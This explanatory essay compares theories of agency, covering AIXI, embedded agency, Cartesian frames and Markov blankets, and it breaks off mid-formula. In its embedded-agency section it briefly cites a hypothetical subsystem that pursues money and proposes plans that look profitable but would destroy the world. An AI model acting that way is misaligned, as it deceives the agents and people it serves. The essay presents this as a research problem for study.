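# How theories of agency differ on boundaries, multiple agents, observers, limits and norms

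## What a theory of agency has to explain, and the five questions that divide the theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Nearly all writers on the subject would accept this definition, but they disagree about what acting is, and therefore about which things act. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists apply the word "agent" to people, cells, firms and programs. A theory of agency is a general account of what makes something an agent, that is, a thing that acts towards goals.

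*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases that any theory of agency has to tell apart. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall moves a good deal, but the energy comes from the ball and its operator. When a bird flaps its wings, the movement starts in the bird. The same contrast can occur within one body, as in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example of raising my arm versus having somebody lift it by the wrist. Causing things to happen is not enough for agency either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* notes that a fire is active with respect to the log it burns, but ants building a nest act in a sense in which the fire does not.

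Philosophers have mostly started from human beings. On their standard theory, an action is roughly something that an agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause in the right way. This fits the raised arm better than it fits the ants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that the theory demands too much of simple organisms, which may act without mental representations. One reply is that the theory covers only intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. Those kinds still have to be described, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, thinks that starting from human beings makes this hard.

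Three cases will serve as tests from here on, because the theories disagree about them.

- A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on when the reading falls below a set point.
- A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient. It moves in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often while the sugar is getting stronger, so that on balance it drifts towards the source.
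- A company owns property, signs contracts and can outlive everyone who works for it.

Some writers on artificial intelligence count a thermostat as an agent. But *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) excludes it by reserving the word for systems that model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the one that best advances their goals.

### The standard model

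Decision theorists and many AI researchers work with one family of models, and the rival theories are easiest to understand as departures from it. These models describe a loop between an agent and its environment, meaning everything outside the agent. In each cycle, the agent produces an action and the environment returns an observation. In computer scientist Marcus Hutter's version (*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2012), the environment also returns a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. For a chess player, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

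A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of the loop. In some definitions, the rule gives probabilities of actions instead. The thermostat's policy is very short. It is to heat if the latest reading is below 20 degrees and otherwise not to, ignoring the rest of the history. A chess player's policy would have to contain a reply to every position that could arise. The agent need not store or consult the rule, since a policy only describes what the agent would do in each case.

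To rank policies, the theorist needs two more ingredients. A probability function assigns each possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1, and a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

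Here $a$ is the action, $s$ ranges over the possible states of the world, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of taking $a$ in state $s$.

Suppose the company is a bakery that is thinking of opening a second shop. Opening has a utility of 50 if the new district likes its bread and −20 if not. Staying with one shop has a utility of 5 either way. If the probability that the district likes the bread is 0.3, opening has an expected utility of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × (−20) = 1, which is less than 5, so the bakery should stay as it is. If the probability is 0.4, the expected utility of opening is 8, so the bakery should open. It may still lose money, but under this theory whether a choice is a mistake depends on what the bakery had reason to expect, not on bad luck afterwards.

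An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. When it makes a series of choices, it has to compare whole policies, because an action that is worse in the short term may make better actions available later.

Nothing so far explains where the bakery got its 0.3. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised, is the extreme case of the model because its definition supplies the probabilities as well. It starts from every environment that a computer program could produce, gives the simpler ones more weight, and maximises expected reward. Hutter writes the whole agent in one line:

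$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards. $k$ is the present cycle, and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. The formula is easier to read starting from the right.

Each $q$ is a program that represents one hypothesis about the environment. $U$ is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program; given $q$ and the agent's actions, it computes the observations and rewards that would follow. The last sum runs over the programs that reproduce everything AIXI has experienced so far, together with one imagined future, and gives each the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. So AIXI favours simple worlds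 but rules out no computable world until the evidence contradicts it. This weighting is called Solomonoff's prior, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

The square brackets hold the total reward from now to the end. Sums and maxima alternate to the left of the brackets. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action in reply. They have to alternate because the agent will choose its later actions after seeing the earlier observations, much as a chess player plans a reply to each move the opponent might make. AIXI then takes the first action of the best plan, receives a real observation, discards the programs that predicted something else and repeats the calculation. It needs no separate drive to explore, because an unfamiliar action is worth trying whenever the knowledge it is likely to bring will raise later rewards by more than the reward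 lost by trying it.

No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI is best thought of as a definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains the sense in which AIXI, as people often say, is optimal: no other agent achieves a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. Another agent may still do better in any single environment. The result also depends heavily on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", constructed by Leike and Hutter, which makes the agent almost certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. Such an agent never departs from the policy and so never finds out that this belief is wrong, even though it is doing as well as it can expect to under its own prior.

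The standard model does little to distinguish the bird from the wall, because it measures how well an agent is doing once we have one. Hutter takes a system to be anything with an input stream and an output stream, and treats this as equivalent to an agent that acts and observes. A wall seems to qualify, since the blow is its input, the collapse is its output, and a very simple policy connects the two. Hutter wants to measure intelligence, which he regards as a matter of degree, without setting a threshold that some systems pass and others fail. Including the wall would be a serious defect only if he were trying to sort agents from other things.

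### Two other places to start

Many biologists begin with living things and ask what distinguishes them from objects such as walls. The John Templeton Foundation (2023), which funds research on agency, describes it as an apparently real and general characteristic of organisms, but one for which biology still has no widely accepted theory. Its example is a film that the biologist David Rogers made in the late 1950s, in which a white blood cell crawls after a zigzagging bacterium, catches it and eats it. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, takes even simpler systems, primitive cells, as its paradigm. It requires an agent to define its own individuality, be an active source of what it does, and regulate its activity by norms. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a progression from such self-maintaining cells to human autonomy. This approach starts from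 a thing that has to keep itself going, rather than from rewards or utilities, and the thing's goals are supposed to follow from that need.

Other authors decline to give a single definition. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton (Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, updated in July 2026) propose that agents differ along several dimensions, each a matter of degree, so that every agent has an "agential profile". They list seven capacities:

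1. Representation: detecting and representing features of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals or values, and using internal resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
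5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

A sponge larva has a low agency profile. It cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on the reef to anchor. A grain of sand in the same current may follow a similar path but has no agency profile at all. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva, or a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, is an agent to some degree. A motion-sensitive light switch has so little agency that hardly anyone would mention it, and a thermostat presumably has about as little.

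A profile is more informative than a yes or a no, and it suits borderline cases, but it does not resolve the deeper disagreements. One can still ask where the system with these capacities ends, or whether the larva really has goals or we just find it convenient to say it does.

### The five questions

Where does the agent stop and the environment begin? Every theory needs a boundary that divides the world into the two, together with the channels between them. In the standard model, the theorist draws this boundary in advance. Other theorists want to derive it, either from statistical relations among the parts of the world or from the processes by which a system builds itself. The boundary's position matters even for the thermostat. If the agent is the box on the wall, its action is to close a switch, but if the agent includes the boiler, its action is to heat the room. The bacterium at least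 has a membrane, but the company, with its payroll, freelancers and landlord, has no obvious equivalent.

Is an agent a single thing, or does it involve other agents? It can involve them in two ways. Some of its parts may have goals or beliefs of their own, or its environment may contain other agents who respond to what it does. The company does both, with its staff inside and its competitors outside, but the two relations raise different theoretical problems. A theorist of composition has to explain how the aims of the staff add up to an aim of the firm, if they do, while the problem for a theorist of coexistence is how the firm can predict rivals who are also predicting it. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group may be composed of agents and also be capable of agency in its own right. Some authors go further and hold that certain agents could not be agents without others around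 them.

Theories of agency differ on whether agency is in the system or ascribed by an observer. Two engineers may agree on exactly how a thermostat works and still disagree about whether it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. A realist thinks they disagree about a fact, such as whether the device has the right internal states. An instrumentalist thinks it is appropriate to say the thermostat "wants" something when saying so yields successful predictions. The best-known version of this view is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as rational.

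Is the agent an ideal, or do computation and matter limit it? AIXI has unlimited computing power, while theories of bounded agents take into account limits on time, memory or computing power. Whether an agent has to be made of a particular material, or run on a particular physical process, is a separate question. Physics does limit how much an agent can compute, and Genewein and colleagues include the minimum energy needed to erase information in their list of fundamental limits. But someone who holds that only living matter can act is making a claim about what an agent is, and on that view more memory would not turn a nonliving machine into an agent. One can also accept the limits on computation and reject the claim about living matter, by holding that a program with very little memory would be the same agent on any machine that ran it.

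Does the theory describe how agents behave or prescribe how they should behave? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents expected utility theory as an account of what criteria an agent's preferences *should* satisfy. If the bakery opens its second shop at a probability of 0.3, it has chosen badly by the theory's standard, but it has not refuted the theory. By contrast, a biologist's account of how bacteria find sugar would be false if the bacteria behaved differently.

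Descriptive theories of agency can include norms, as prescriptive theories do. Barandiaran and colleagues describe agents as having norms of their own, standards of success or failure that hold for the system whatever anyone else wants from it. On this view, a bacterium that can no longer regulate its exchanges with its surroundings is failing by its own standard. The thermostat also has a standard, but the householder chose it. Expected utility theory prescribes how the bakery should choose given its utilities, but leaves open whether it should want a second shop.

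## Theories that take the boundary as given

In the standard model, the modeller decides where the agent ends before the loop begins. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, from the university textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include a worm, a lamp and a corporation. The definition doesn't specify where the corporation ends. The modeller sets that boundary by fixing the channels for actions and observations and assuming that nothing else crosses it.

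Under this assumption, the environment cannot damage the agent's memory or alter its policy, and its response to an action doesn't depend on the reasoning behind that action. If the thermostat switches the heating on at six o'clock, the room warms at the same rate whatever rule the thermostat followed.

In return, the modeller can vary the agent while holding the world still. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines the value of an agent in an environment as

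$$V(f,E) = U(\mathit{effects}(f,E))$$

where $f$ is the agent's policy, $E$ is the environment, $\mathit{effects}(f,E)$ is the sequence of states that the two produce together, and $U$ is a score for the whole sequence. Because $f$ and $E$ are separate arguments, one can replace $f$ and leave $E$ alone. The optimal value in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) depends on the same separation: it is the highest value that any policy can reach (or approach) in one fixed environment.

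Fixed channels make it easy to evaluate counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. For example, an engineer who wonders whether the thermostat should switch at 18 degrees instead of 20 can run a model of the same house through the same winter twice and compare the fuel bills. The standard model needs counterfactuals because an agent takes only one action at a time, and calling that action the best means comparing it with actions that never happened.

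### Moving the line

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which Abel and colleagues take from Klein's recollections of him. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of what the person acts and observes with. When she uses it to feel her way along a dark corridor, it seems natural to put the stick on her side of the boundary. If she stops to check it for cracks, the stick is an object in her environment. The boundary may also move as an agent learns. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as the agent's control and understanding of its environment grow.

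Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that moving the boundary changes some quantities but not others. His example is a program that learns to play a video game. The game produces a high-resolution screen, a first step shrinks the image, and a neural network uses the small image to estimate $Q^*$, the total future reward that each action would bring if the program played optimally from then on. We can count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player. The program runs identically either way, but $Q^*$ will generally differ, because the best play given the full screen may depend on details missing from the small image.

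Jiang reduces this to a minimal case. Half the time the learner is in situation A, where its only action gives a reward of 1, and half the time it is in situation B, where the action gives 0. The learner cannot tell A from B, and its only hypothesis is that the action gives a reward of 0.5. If its inability to tell them apart belongs to the agent, there are two situations and the hypothesis is wrong in both. If it belongs to the environment, there is one situation, in which the reward depends on a coin flip, and 0.5 is the correct expected reward. A standard theorem about such learners guarantees an average reward of at least $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$ under the first description and at least 0.5 under the second. The learner averages 0.5 in either case, since it has only one action.

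Jiang lists what changes with the boundary:

- the value of each state, and of each action in a state, whether under a given policy or under the best one;
- the optimal policy, and the reward it would earn;
- the Bellman error, which measures how far an estimate of future reward disagrees with the next reward plus the estimate made one step later.

Moving the boundary does not change the average total reward that a fixed policy earns from the start. Anyone can measure that average by running the policy many times, without deciding where the agent ends. Suppose the thermostat's sensor rounds to the nearest degree. The fuel bill is the same whether the rounding counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. But if it counts as part of the agent, the optimal policy may respond to tenths of a degree, which this device can never use.

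The extreme choice, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", counts even the state of the game's random number generator as something the environment presents to the agent. The game is then deterministic, and the optimal player knows every outcome in advance. A real program may learn nothing by imitating such a player. For example, a game might end at two doors with a prize behind one of them. A player who cannot see the prize should use the earlier moves to make one door as likely as possible to be the right one. But a player who can see it will win whatever it does before reaching the doors, so the program learns nothing useful from its early moves.

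Jiang's Proposition 10 concerns what a learner can find out from data, although Abel and colleagues cite it as showing that quantities such as the optimal policy depend on the boundary. Jiang's argument for that dependence is in the list above. Call a set of candidate value functions realizable if it contains the true $Q^*$. According to the proposition, there is a finite set of candidates and an error margin $\epsilon$ such that, for any sample size $n$ and any $\delta > 0$, an adversary can choose the data source so that no algorithm can determine from $n$ samples whether the set is realizable, up to error $\epsilon$, with success probability at least $1/2 + \delta$.

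The proof extends the two-situation case to many situations. The only candidate is the constant 0.5. The adversary either flips a coin for every payment or fixes each situation's payment in advance by a hidden rule. If there are so many situations that the learner never meets the same one twice, the two sources produce data that look alike. A learner that could retry a situation would soon be able to tell which source it had, but Jiang notes that this is probably possible only in simulations.

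He shows that a guarantee for one common learning algorithm can be proved without quantities that depend on the boundary, but he does not conclude that theorists should abandon those quantities. For a theory of agency, his result means that we can ask how well a system does, but not whether it is doing as well as possible, without first saying where it ends.

### Agents inside their environments

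Jiang still assumes a boundary, though one that can be moved. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of safe AI, argue in *Embedded Agency* that agents in the real world have no well-defined input and output channels. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and because nothing in the game can touch his brain, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, she can rebuild herself, and her decisions are themselves facts about the world.

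Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as their model of Alexei. AIXI is uncomputable, but the worlds it deals with are computable, so the agent is made of a "more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. They call such agents dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. They sort what we do not understand about embedded agents into four areas, but insist that these are aspects of one problem.

In decision theory, the clean counterfactuals are lost. Emmy can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and she cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten, the probability that she takes the five is zero. To find the expected utility of taking the five, she needs the probability of some result $B$ given that action $A$, and this is

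$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\ \&\ A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

The problem gets worse if she reasons by proof. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the ten. It receives whichever bill it takes. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten. But consider the statement $P$: "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

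Suppose $P$ had a proof. The program would find it and take the five dollars. The first half of $P$ would then be true, since the program gets 5. The second half would also be true, because the program does not take the ten, and standard logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the program can prove this. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. Therefore $P$ has a proof, and given enough time the program finds it and takes the five dollars.

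Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheat slightly by having the program treat the two bills differently. If it treats them more equally, its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs, which is little better. Further thought does not help, because the false belief about the ten makes the program act in a way that keeps the belief from being tested.

The second area is embedded world-models. Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about a world that contains her, so the possibilities she considers do not include the truth. Many guarantees about learning assume that they do. More computing power does not solve this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is not itself computable, so if the environment contains a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses do not include the true environment.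 Emmy also cannot work out everything that follows from what she knows, which is the problem of logical uncertainty.

Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds or becomes a more intelligent successor and needs that successor to keep serving its goals. Subsystem alignment concerns conflict within an agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world creates a part that only tries to make money, and that part proposes plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world.

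These difficulties do not affect all agents equally. A thermostat has no model of itself, so it cannot run into the five-and-ten problem, and two fixed channels describe it well enough unless something like damp damages its wiring. As far as anyone knows, bacteria do not reason about their own choices. Of the three, the company is most like Emmy. It forecasts its own sales, plans its own reorganisation, and has competitors that may reason much as it does. The dualistic picture is therefore least adequate for the agents that reason most, which is awkward because the theory's ideal agent, AIXI, is an extreme case of such a reasoner.

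### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's later work keeps the idea of free choice and gives up the idea that there is one correct place to draw the line. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start with a set $W$ of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ is a triple

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot : A\times E\to W,$$

where $A$ is the set of options open to the agent and $E$ is the set of possible states of the environment. The function takes one element from each and returns the world that results. If the sets are small, we can write the frame as a matrix with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. The worlds may be as coarse as we like.

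Suppose that Alice and Bob are deciding about dinner. Either of them can order a pizza, and if neither does, they cook. The pizza place may be closed, in which case they eat at home whatever they wanted. If Alice and Bob together are the agent, the frame looks like this:

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Order** | pizza | home |
| **Cook** | home | home |

Strictly, the pair has four options, since each of them can order or not. Three of the four lead to an order and have identical rows. Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames as equivalent if they differ only by duplicate rows or columns, so two rows are enough. (If the worlds in $W$ recorded who made the phone call, the rows would differ and we would have to keep them.)

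Now let Alice be the agent and put Bob in the environment:

| | Open, Bob orders | Open, Bob does not | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice orders** | pizza | pizza | home |
| **Alice does not** | pizza | home | home |

The definition of "ensure" comes from Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. Let $S$ be a set of possible worlds, such as those in which they eat at home. The agent can ensure $S$ if it has an option that leads to a world in $S$ whatever the environment does:

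$$\exists a\in A\ \ \forall e\in E:\ \ a\cdot e\in S.$$

This means that at least one row of the matrix lies entirely in $S$. Alice and Bob together can ensure that they eat at home, because every entry in the "Cook" row is "home". Alice alone cannot, because each of her rows contains "pizza", since Bob may order while the place is open. Nobody in either frame can ensure pizza.

The two matrices describe the same evening. Let $X$ be the set of Alice's choices, $Y$ the set of Bob's, and $Z$ the set of possible states of the pizza place, and let $f(x,y,z)$ be the resulting dinner. Both frames use $f$, but the couple's frame groups its arguments as $(X\times Y,\ Z)$ and Alice's groups them as $(X,\ Y\times Z)$. Moving Bob from the agent to the environment moves his choice from the "there exists" side of the definition to the "for all" side, so it can never add to what the agent can ensure. How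 much it takes away depends on $f$. For example, if an order needed both their signatures, Alice alone could still ensure dinner at home by refusing to sign.

An agent can prevent $S$ if some row contains no world in $S$, and it controls $S$ if it can both ensure and prevent $S$. By this standard, the couple does not control whether they eat at home, because they cannot prevent it.

### Do frames derive the boundary?

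It is hard to see how they could. We had to sort the choices into $A$ and $E$ before we could write down either matrix. The mathematics also doesn't mark the rows as the agent's. Swapping the rows and columns of the couple's matrix gives an equally good frame in which the pizza place is the agent and Alice and Bob are its environment. We can even write a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight.

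The matrix also has the clean counterfactuals built in. When we compare Alice's two rows, we hold the column fixed, so we assume that Bob's choice would have been the same whatever she did. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent with a copy might regard itself as controlling both, depending on how it draws the boundary around itself. If Bob is an exact copy of Alice who has had the same experiences, she can arguably ensure dinner at home by deciding not to order, since Bob will decide the same. Her matrix implies that she cannot, because it includes a column in which Bob orders even when she does not. The theory can represent either view of Alice, but it does not determine which is right. The five-and-ten problem was a problem of this kind.

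*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that a frame, like a dualistic model, comes with the agent already separated from the environment. It derives the rest of the standard model, namely outputs, inputs and time, from the frame. An agent's outputs are whatever it can control, including remote effects. We therefore don't have to decide whether the walker's output is the movement of her hand or that of the stick, because if she can ensure both, both are outputs. An agent's inputs are whatever it can make its choices depend on. An agent that has to pick "umbrella" or "no umbrella" without looking outside cannot observe the rain. If it can look first, it has two further options, which are to take the umbrella only if it is raining and to take it only if it is not. In general, an agent observes whether $S$ holds if, for any two of its options, it also has one that matches the first when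 $S$ is true and the second when $S$ is false. It follows that, as long as the environment has at least one possible state, no agent can observe what it controls. If it could, it would have an option that makes $S$ true exactly when $S$ is false, which is a contradiction.

A better reply is that there may be no unique boundary to derive. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a corporation in which a personal assistant is a sub-agent of the sales department and of the whole corporation, but not of the finance department. A theory that picked out one of these as the real agent would be mistaken. We need a way to describe how the assistant's options are related to the department's and the department's to the firm's, and frames provide it. They also show which facts depend on where the boundary is drawn. Nobody can ensure pizza in either of the frames above, whereas only the couple can ensure dinner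 at home.

This seems right about the company, but it does not help with the atmosphere. If every way of dividing up the world is allowed, something else has to explain why only some divisions yield agents. The ability to ensure things is a poor candidate. A bacterium usually gets closer to the sugar, but it cannot ensure this because an unlucky series of tumbles could take it anywhere. Frames cannot express "usually" because they contain no probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to future work. The thermostat raises a different problem because it has only one policy. A frame with several rows for it describes the options of whoever designed or set it. Frames therefore compare boundaries that somebody has already drawn. Other theorists look for the boundary in the statistics of the world, as a layer of variables (a Markov blanket) that makes the inside of a system independent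 of the outside.

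## Boundaries derived from statistical independence

To define a Markov blanket exactly, Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write $z$ for the inside of a system, $s$ for the outside and $b$ for the blanket, and require that

$$p(s,z\mid b)=p(s\mid b)\,p(z\mid b).$$

The inside and outside may be closely related, but once we know the state of the Markov blanket between them, learning more about one tells us nothing new about the other. Strictly, a blanket is the smallest set of variables that has this property.

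The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify calculations with probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts his example of a burglar alarm. Movement in the house or a power surge sets off the alarm. The movement may come from a burglar or the neighbour's cat. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone the owner if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

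We can add some numbers. Suppose the alarm goes off on one day in five. Gloria phones with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't, and for John the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. Then:

- Gloria phones with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.
- John phones with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.
- Both phone with probability 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.16.

If the owner has heard from John, the probability that Gloria phones too is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, so John's call is evidence about Gloria's. But if the owner already knows that the alarm went off, the probability that Gloria phones is 0.9 whether or not John has phoned, which means the alarm screens off John's call from Gloria's.

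In a graph with arrows from causes to effects, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes (its parents), its direct effects (its children) and the other causes of those effects (its co-parents). The blanket of "movement" is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, although it is independent of movement, it becomes relevant to movement once the state of the alarm is known. Suppose there is movement on one day in ten and, independently, a surge on one day in nine, and that either one always sets off the alarm. This again gives an alarm on one day in five. When the alarm sounds, the probability of movement is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If the owner then learns that there was a surge, the probability falls back to 0.1, because the surge already explains the alarm. Including co-parents causes no problem here, but it does when theorists treat the blanket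 as the boundary of an agent.

### From blankets to agents

The neuroscientist Karl Friston treats blankets in this way in his free energy principle. According to the principle, a self-organising system has to keep a quantity called variational free energy low if it is to cope with its environment:

$$F = D_{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid y)\big)-\ln p(y)$$

Here $y$ is what the system senses, $x$ stands for the hidden causes of $y$, $p$ is a model of how the two are related, and $q(x)$ is the system's current estimate of the causes. The first term, which is never negative, measures how far this estimate is from the best one given $y$. The second term, $-\ln p(y)$, is large when the model makes the sensed data improbable. A system can lower $F$ by improving its estimate, which is Friston's account of perception, or by acting so that it senses something more probable. For example, a bacterium whose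 model makes a high sugar level probable can lower its free energy by swimming to where there is more sugar.

This theory requires a boundary between the hidden causes and the system that estimates them. Friston uses a Markov blanket as this boundary and divides it into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) regard the result as one of the most comprehensive accounts of the loop between perception and action.

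Friston's main demonstration, from 2013, is a simulated "primordial soup". Particles drift through a viscous fluid and affect one another at short range through Newtonian and electrochemical forces, except that a third of them exert no electrochemical force. They settle into a blob. Friston then looks for a blanket in four steps:

1. He draws an arrow from one particle to another if the first affects the second electrochemically.
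2. He picks the eight most densely connected particles and calls them internal.
3. He traces their parents, children and co-parents, which form the blanket. All the other particles are external.
4. He calls a blanket particle sensory if it has an external parent, and active otherwise.

On a plot of the soup, the blanket particles surround the internal ones, rather like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising because the particles are densely packed and mostly affect their neighbours. They also ask why the arrows leave out the Newtonian forces, and point out that a different threshold for drawing an arrow would give a very different graph. The second step matters most for our question, because Friston chooses which particles count as internal and the method then finds their blanket. If he had picked eight other particles, he would have found another blanket.

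Kirchhoff and colleagues claimed in 2018 that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as at least a rudimentary agent that optimises the evidence for its own existence (quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues).

### A blanket in a model and a boundary in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues think that this literature confuses what they call Pearl blankets with what they call Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model, as a contour line is a feature of a map, whereas a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. The usefulness of Pearl blankets in statistics is no evidence that Friston blankets exist.

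An earlier version of the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues uses the knee-jerk reflex to show that a statistically correct Markov blanket can include things nobody would call part of a patient's boundary, such as a doctor's hammer. The hammer makes neurons in the patient's spine fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire. If we take the brain's command as the inside, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is a co-parent, so the hammer is part of the blanket. If we take the spinal neurons as the inside instead, the hammer is still in the blanket, now as a parent. If someone else might kick the patient's leg, that kick is in the blanket too, because it is another cause of the leg's movement.

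The blanket also depends on how finely we divide the causal chain. The hammer hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If we add these steps to the graph, the hammer no longer connects directly to the neurons, so it is not part of their blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that detecting a blanket is not enough to establish where the agent ends. A theorist who claims that the boundary is real needs further premises to justify it.

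In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, one of the published commentaries, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcome the distinction but object to making it sharp. They see a continuum from purely instrumental readings of a blanket to readings on which it really exists. Their view has some merit, because if the chemistry inside a bacterium is independent of the chemistry outside once we know the state of the membrane, the membrane is the obvious explanation. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Bruineberg and colleagues also quote, similarly holds that a blanket in a model indicates that some boundary is responsible for the independence, though a system may have several boundaries at once and they may shift. Treating the blanket as evidence of a boundary is reasonable, but we still have to examine the bacterium to find out what that boundary is.

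Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, doubt that living systems usually have blankets. The rule about parents, children and co-parents holds for graphs without loops, but an organism has many loops, both internally and with its surroundings, and is far from equilibrium. In the linear systems that they and two colleagues analysed, influence travels around these loops and connects parts that have no direct link. For most settings of the parameters, inside and outside remained dependent given the state of the boundary, even though the boundary was the only physical route between them. Finding a membrane is therefore not enough to show that there is a blanket. Aguilera and Buckley do not claim that such systems can never have blankets, and nobody has yet extended the analysis to nonlinear systems.

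Memory is a simple way this can happen. Suppose a company emailed a customer last week and both remember the message. Today's emails, which are the current state of the boundary, do not mention it. Given only today's emails, what the company remembers is still informative about what the customer remembers.

Beck and Ramstead avoid this by conditioning on the whole history of the boundary instead of its present state. The full record of emails explains the shared memory. This works cleanly if each boundary variable is driven from one side only. Conditioning on a variable driven from both sides would make the two sides dependent again, just as conditioning on the alarm makes movement and power surges dependent.

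### Boundaries that leak

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, builds leakage into his definition. He calls the boundary of a living system an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A living system, as he defines it, meets four conditions:

- (a) It is part of the world.
- (b) It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which he calls the viscera, from everything else.
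- (c) The boundary has an active part, which carries influence outwards, and a passive part, which carries influence inwards.
- (d) The boundary and the viscera together implement a decision-making process that keeps all four conditions true.

The viscera mostly control the features in the active part, and the environment mostly controls those in the passive part. Critch adds this distinction because he wants to view the system as taking actions, and he thinks decision theory needs a boundary with separate parts for action and perception. The equation for a Markov blanket does not divide the boundary into these parts. It also stays the same if we swap $s$ and $z$, so we cannot use it to identify which side is the organism.

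At each time $t$, Critch describes the whole world by four variables: the viscera $V_t$, the active boundary $A_t$, the passive boundary $P_t$ and the environment $E_t$. He then measures the leakage in each direction:

$$\text{Infil}=\operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \,\big|\, V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

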